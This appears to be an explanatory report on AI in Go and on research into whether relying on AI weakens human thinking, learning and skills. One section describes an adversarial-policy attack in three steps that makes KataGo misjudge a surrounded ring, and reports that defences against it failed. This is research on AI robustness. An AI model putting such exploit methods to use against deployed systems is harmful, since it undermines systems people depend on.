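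Counting upsets would test Lee's claim. A study could compare, for example, how often players ranked 50th to 100th beat top-ten players before 2016 and how often they do now. Nobody seems to have published that count, so for now the claim is the impression of a very well-informed observer who left professional competition in 2019.

When he extended the claim to society, he was mainly comparing people who actively use AI with people who don't, or who only ask it questions. This is another problem, because in professional Go practically everyone uses AI intensively. If the gap there has grown, then giving everyone the same tool doesn't make them equal, which is a different and possibly more serious worry.

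### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In January 2019, Shin, then 18, lost to HanDol, the program Lee would play that December. Aju News reported that he said afterwards his generation of professionals would struggle to win even if they worked hard. In July 2026, he won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul.

Shin placed two handicap stones on the board before KataGo's first move in every game. He had five hours of thinking time, then 30 seconds a move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and was not allowed to calculate while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *South Korean Go player Shin Jin-seo defeats KataGo* (2026). Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* explains that the organizers chose the handicap and time limits to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

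| Game | Date (July 2026) | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 or 299 |
| 3 | 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

*Ten Years After Lee Se-dol* (Lee Bok-jin, 2026) presented Shin's first game against KataGo as proof that even he could not beat AI. KataGo surprised Shin with an early move, and he lost badly. He had aimed to win all three games, but after this loss he thought even one win would be hard.

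For the second game, Shin chose the flying dagger, a long sequence that settles a large part of the board early and leaves the program less space to catch up. The plan worked, but KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and at one point Shin believed he was losing. He held on to win after nearly five hours. Cheon (2026), in *'Humanity's Representative' Shin Jin-seo Beats AI with Two Stones*, calls it the first win by any professional over KataGo in an official game. Cheon puts the game at 290 moves, while the Chinese newspaper reports 299.

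Shin then won the third game without much trouble. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting and take safe territory. The Chinese site Guancha, citing Yonhap, reported that he did not attack until move 80 and turned the strength he gained at the top and in the centre into more territory. Cheon's report on the final game, *Shin Jin-seo Routs KataGo*, called the series a dramatic comeback. Shin received 250 million won and a car.

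#### How big was his head start?

Guancha puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. Yangcheng Evening News values two stones at about 17 points.

A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Moving first in Go is worth about six points. An extra move is worth about twice that, because it turns a six-point deficit into a six-point lead. A player who starts with two stones on the board has both advantages, and so leads by about 6 + 12 = 18 points.

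Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. If he began each with a lead of 18.5 points, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second and 7 in the third. On an equal board, gains of that size would have meant two clear defeats for Shin, although both sides would have played differently.

Shin also had far more time than KataGo. In the second game, KataGo made about 150 moves, so it could have thought for at most about 50 minutes. If the reported four hours and 50 minutes cover the whole game, Shin used about four hours.

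Because of the handicap, the result does not show that people have caught up with AI. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* could easily give that impression, since the headline leaves the handicap out. But according to a Busan Ilbo headline, Shin said that he had not beaten AI, but was now sure he had narrowed the gap.

#### Has he narrowed it?

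Some evidence suggests that he has. Guancha, citing Yonhap, reports that most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose and would have counted one win as a success. It also cites the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which noted that KataGo had won overwhelmingly in its earlier two-stone games against professionals. Lee's experience was similar. He won his first two-stone game against HanDol in 2019, after the program missed a simple capture, and lost his other one. In March he recalled losing to AI in later games even with two stones, and said he had barely won when the AI had 20 seconds a move and he had no time limit.

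That last game suggests another explanation, that the time limits made a large difference. Shin may also be stronger than the professionals who lost earlier, without people in general having become more competitive with AI. Three games is also a very small sample, since a player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about a quarter of the time.

Programs may also play slightly worse in handicap games than in even ones. When KataGo gives a handicap, it starts with an estimated chance of winning near zero, and AlphaGo's play in 2016 deteriorated sharply once its own estimate had fallen. KataGo plays better from behind, partly because it also tracks the score, but a two-stone handicap probably still understates its advantage in even games.

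The match shows that the best human player, given plenty of time against a program that has to move quickly, is now about two stones weaker than KataGo. That is a huge difference among professionals, but it is small enough for a person to understand much of what the program is doing and prepare a plan against it, which Lee could not do in 2016.

Yangcheng Evening News pointed out that, whatever the handicap, human players back off when KataGo starts a fight because they assume it has already calculated the consequences. A human opponent might be bluffing or have miscalculated. Shin's strategy of avoiding fights was sensible, but it meant giving up the kind of game at which bold players like Lee excelled.

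### The weakness an amateur could use

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo on equal terms in February 2023, three years before Shin needed two stones to win, according to Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Pelrine used a strategy that would fail against a competent human.

A program had discovered the strategy. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, several of them at the research organization FAR AI, described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022. They trained the program only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Asia Economy reported Gleave as saying that it had played more than a million games to find the blind spots, and that finding them was "surprisingly easy". The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to ordinary amateurs.

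The most successful version works in three stages:

1. The attacker puts a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, while playing elsewhere from time to time.
3. KataGo goes on treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

A human player would usually notice the danger well before the end, but KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays high until just before the capture, much as AlphaGo's did after Move 78. This is probably because neural networks assess whether a group is safe using patterns from their training, and large rings almost never appear in games between good players. Training through self-play made KataGo very strong in positions that arise from strong play but left it untested in many others.

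Pelrine, a co-author of the study, learned the method from the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. It also worked against other leading programs, which suggests that it exploits something about how they all learn. Shin won by playing ordinary Go instead, so his wins are better evidence of skill at the game than Pelrine's, which are more useful for understanding the programs.

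#### Has anyone repaired it?

Defences against such attacks have worked only in part. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and the original attacker then did much worse. But in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that none of the three defences they tested withstood attack: training on positions constructed by hand, training in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing the usual type of network with a transformer.

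Each time, they trained a new attacker against the improved program, and the attacker won most of the games. It won about nine games in ten against the version of KataGo trained on the hand-made positions. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

The researchers had expected Go to be one of the easier places to fix such a fault, because the rules are simple and the programs already play far better than people. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test in which a leading Go program withstands attackers trained specifically against it. Even in Go, a program that is almost always right can completely misjudge a position that a person would judge correctly at a glance. A professional who studies with KataGo is very unlikely to meet such a position in a tournament, so the weakness does little to reduce its value as a teacher.

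## Do people who rely on AI stop thinking for themselves, as Lee warns?

Many do, at least while they are using it. In experiments, most people who ask AI for help accept its answer even when it is wrong. People usually learn less when AI does the work for them, but they can learn more when it explains things and leaves the work to them. The evidence that experienced people lose existing skills is much weaker. One study of doctors suggests they do, and two others found no sign of it.

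### What Lee is warning about

In April Lee warned that people could lose the initiative in their thinking. UNIST reported that he said at his university on 6 May that AI can produce stronger and faster answers, but "people still have to decide what questions are worth asking" and how to understand and apply the answers. This suggests that his April warning was about who directs the thinking at least as much as about people getting worse at it.

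According to Jo, he said in July that people outside Go also seem to be using AI "without really understanding it". A Go player who copies a move without understanding it will probably discover what they missed within the hour, while an office worker who passes on an AI-written report may take months to do so, if they ever do.

At the May event, his old rival Lee Chang-ho made a related point about learning: "Seeing the correct move is different from understanding the process behind it." A player who has only seen the move can repeat it in the same position, but needs to understand why it worked to know what to do when one stone is somewhere else.

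Researchers have tested three claims that fit these remarks: that people accept wrong answers from AI, that they learn less when it helps them, and that they lose skills they once had. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone hands a mental task to a tool. This is often harmless, as when someone writes down a phone number. A more serious possibility is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because a tool now does the work.

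### Do people accept wrong answers?

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles like this one, in which the tempting answer is wrong.

In their first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8%.

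| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77% compared with 65%, although about half of its advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over one part of a problem, such as a sum to a calculator, and still reasons about the rest.

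The 79.8% figure makes the damage look worse than it was. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got most of the puzzles wrong. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted it and followed its advice about 42% of the time, but their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where they followed the wrong advice, they would probably have been wrong without it. They probably would have been right in the other third, which is still a large loss.

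Another experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had something to gain. The researchers paid some participants 20 cents for every correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% for the others. This is a large improvement, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

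People were more likely to follow AI's mistakes if they trusted it more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. A separate study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that people given AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

These are laboratory puzzles, and people may behave differently in their own jobs. Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). The workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These answers fit the experiments, but people are not very good at judging how hard they have thought.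 The survey also doesn't show whether trust made the workers careless or they trusted AI most with easy tasks that needed little thought.

### When is it sensible to follow AI?

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be the best choice when it is more accurate than the person asking. Their own results show how low the bar can be. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, and people go on using it as they did in the first experiment, their expected score is:

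**Accuracy = 71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q)**

This reaches 45.8%, the score of people working alone, when *q* is about 0.36, and about 51% when *q* is 0.5. A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore made people slightly more accurate on average, presumably because they asked it about puzzles they found hard and rejected some of its mistakes.

If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, participants would have scored about 69% by behaving the same way and 95% by copying every answer. Thinking for themselves would have made them less accurate. This weakens the case for discouraging reliance on AI purely because it makes mistakes.

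There is a third option, which is to use the AI's answer but check it first. Checking is worth the trouble when:

**(1 − q) × d × L > c**

- **q** is the chance that the AI's answer is right.
- **d** is the chance that a check finds and corrects an error.
- **L** is the cost of an error that nobody catches.
- **c** is the cost of the check.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a five-minute check catches 60% of its errors. A check then prevents an error in 3% of cases, or about once in every 33 checks. Those 33 checks take about 2.8 hours, so checking is worthwhile if a mistake would be worse than losing that much time. It would make sense before signing a contract but not when choosing a film. The table shows how the results change with a different AI or a different person.

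| AI is right | A check catches | Checks per error prevented | Worth it if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% of errors | 33 | 2.8 hours |
| 99% | 60% of errors | 167 | 14 hours |
| 95% | 30% of errors | 67 | 5.6 hours |

As AI gets better, people have good reason to check it less, and the rare mistakes that remain are more likely to get through. How well people understand the subject matters more for Lee's warning. Those who understand it less well catch fewer errors, so they gain less from checking and have less reason to do it. If relying on AI also stops people from learning, it could gradually make them both worse at checking and less inclined to do it.

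The formula doesn't count practice as a benefit of checking. A person who works through the answer may learn something even when the AI was right.

### Do people learn less?

The best-known school trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics without AI, another used an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints and did not directly reveal the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

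| Group | Practice, compared with no AI | Exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch", as Bastani and colleagues put it, and did worse once they lost it. Headlines such as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* are accurate for these students but not for those with the tutor.

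The tutor avoided the harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems correctly. A teacher who sees excellent homework done with AI can therefore conclude very little about what the student has learned.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers similar evidence from logic puzzles. People's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did later without it. Participants who had asked for AI's help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, though, so those who did may have been weaker from the start.

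#### Programmers learning something new

Adults at work have the same problem. Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) reported an experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* on programmers learning Trio, a code library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Those who used AI understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI coding assistants, so the result goes against its commercial interest, which makes it easier to believe.

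The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and none of them knew Trio. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

The programmers who used AI scored 17 percentage points lower than the other group, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. InfoQ (2026) describes their score as 17% lower, the same number as in the Turkish trial, but the two results are not comparable because the Turkish students' grades were 17% lower in relative terms.

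The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code does not work. Programmers need this skill to check code written by AI, so the participants were furthest behind in what they would need most if they kept using it.

The experiment was small, but larger ones have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved performance at first but reduced it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people had to work alone. An average person who had used AI would then rank below about two-thirds of those who had not.

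#### When AI helps people learn

The clearest contrary result is in Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half, chosen at random, could use any AI tool. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

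The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI. The effect was modest, since 7.2 points is about a third of a question on the five-question first test, but it was in the opposite direction from the other trials.

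The difference probably lies in what AI replaced. The Turkish students needed practice at solving problems, and the chatbot solved the problems for them. The undergraduates mostly needed to understand facts and how they fit together, which a good explanation can help a lot with. The undergraduates who had AI spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching.

They also used AI sensibly. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and found that 61% of the AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while only 9% had it do the work for them. Most of the rest did both. The students who delegated handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. Participants had a reason to learn because they knew their pay depended on their performance, whereas a student at home with an essay due soon has a stronger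 reason to delegate.

On the morning of Lee's warning, Hyunjung Choi presented Google's education model, LearnLM, in Seoul. In 2025 the LearnLM team had compared it with pre-written hints and with human tutors on a mathematics platform for secondary schools. Students who had LearnLM's help did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. However, human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before the students saw them, so the trial didn't measure how well the model would do unsupervised. Contractor and Reyes point out that such comparisons also don't measure how much AI adds to ordinary study. Still, the results suggest that a careful AI tutor could be valuable to a child who has no human one.

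Most of these experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people who trust them will accept fewer wrong answers. But greater accuracy does little for learning, because a student who copies a correct solution may learn no more than one who copies a wrong one.

#### Weren't people just as worried about calculators?

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time without a similar loss of knowledge. This difference is a reason to think that the worry about AI is better founded than the old fear that calculators would stop children from learning mathematics.

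The explanation uses Shaw and Nave's distinction. A calculator can do the arithmetic when a student works out how long a 300-kilometre journey takes at 80 kilometres an hour, but the student still has to realize that they need to divide 300 by 80. If the student pastes the whole question into a chatbot, it can also do that step, which is the one the exercise was meant to teach.

This is convincing for schoolwork, although FutureEd is right that one study doesn't settle how common the problem is or how much harm it does. The history of calculators also suggests that some loss may be acceptable. Many adults are probably slower at long division than their grandparents were, and few of them mind. They still need enough feeling for numbers to notice when they have pressed the wrong key.

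### Do people lose skills they already had?

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

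Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the day. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

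A fall of six percentage points is large, and it happened at all four centres. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

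Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They could not adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no data on it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers this omission important.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the system was introduced. If they had only become dependent on AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it hints that the patients or the workload had also changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost exactly the same before and after.

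Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months and suggested that they might only have changed their habits, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A doctor who is used to seeing a mark on the screen may search less attentively when there isn't one. This would be just as bad for the patient that day, but it should be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

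#### Two studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial was better designed to answer this question. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

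| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but hardly helped the experienced ones.

The Norwegian trial was large enough to make a loss as big as the Polish one unlikely, but not to rule out a smaller one. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data fit anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. Both studies could still be right, because the Norwegian one did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. If doctors used to AI overlook mainly tiny growths, only the Polish measure would show it.

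*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, discusses a third study, by Okumura and colleagues. They followed doctors at one centre for three years and found that they did no worse in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The team included developers of the AI system, who had an interest in the result, but three years of follow-up is much more informative than three months.

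Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore possible but unproven, and there is currently more evidence against it than for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

Hospitals use these systems to help doctors find more adenomas. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors working without AI might already have been relying on it on other days. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without examining each trial.

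#### Essays and brain activity

Zhou also mentions a small MIT study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), as possible evidence of declining skill. Volunteers wrote essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity, and those using ChatGPT showed the least engagement. The study falls well short of showing that AI damages the brain, though many people have read it that way. Someone who takes the lift uses their legs less than someone who takes the stairs, but that doesn't show their legs have weakened. To show a lasting loss, researchers would need to test the same people without AI over a much longer period.

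*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students' memory of programs they had just written. Right after the task, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

This is good evidence that the AI users paid less attention to their work. On one task they also finished in about half the time. But they probably never learned much of the code, so the result belongs with the evidence on learning less. It doesn't show whether they became worse programmers.

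### Which ways of using AI preserved learning?

The most consistent finding is that people do better when they ask AI for hints or explanations and produce the answer themselves. In the Turkish trial, hints removed most of the harm. Among the programmers in Anthropic's study, those who asked AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, InfoQ reported. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions.

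In most of these studies, though, people chose for themselves how to use AI. The programmers who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, and might have scored well however they had worked. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which students got hints. *AI Cosmos* (2026) also compared different designs, in a study about the bar exam for lawyers. People learned about 0.56 standard deviations more from a guided system than from a plain assistant. The guided system's advantage over an AI that acted as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance.

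Trying the problem first also seems to help. Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave adults AI explanations of maths problems, and those who had attempted the problem before reading the explanation benefited most. The attempt presumably shows people what they don't understand, so they know what to look for. It should also make wrong answers easier to spot. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that people were less likely to rely too much on AI when the system forced them to stop and think. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reported that people offloaded less of their thinking to AI when they got feedback on how they were thinking.

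Regular tests without AI may be the simplest safeguard. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of users linked to two major contests. The researchers attribute this to contests without AI letting through people who use it to practise better and excluding those who use it instead of practising. Such contests may only reveal the difference between the two groups, but people who know that one is coming have a reason to practise properly. This may also help explain why professional Go players have improved with AI, since they study with it and then have to play without it.

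None of this research tests Lee's point, made most clearly in May, that people must decide which questions are worth asking. In nearly every experiment, the researchers chose the questions. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, describes AI as changing how people think particularly when they are framing a problem, before they have asked the AI anything. If that is right, the usual experiment begins too late to detect the effect. The closest thing to evidence is that the people who learned most from AI were often those who had worked out what they did not understand and asked about it.
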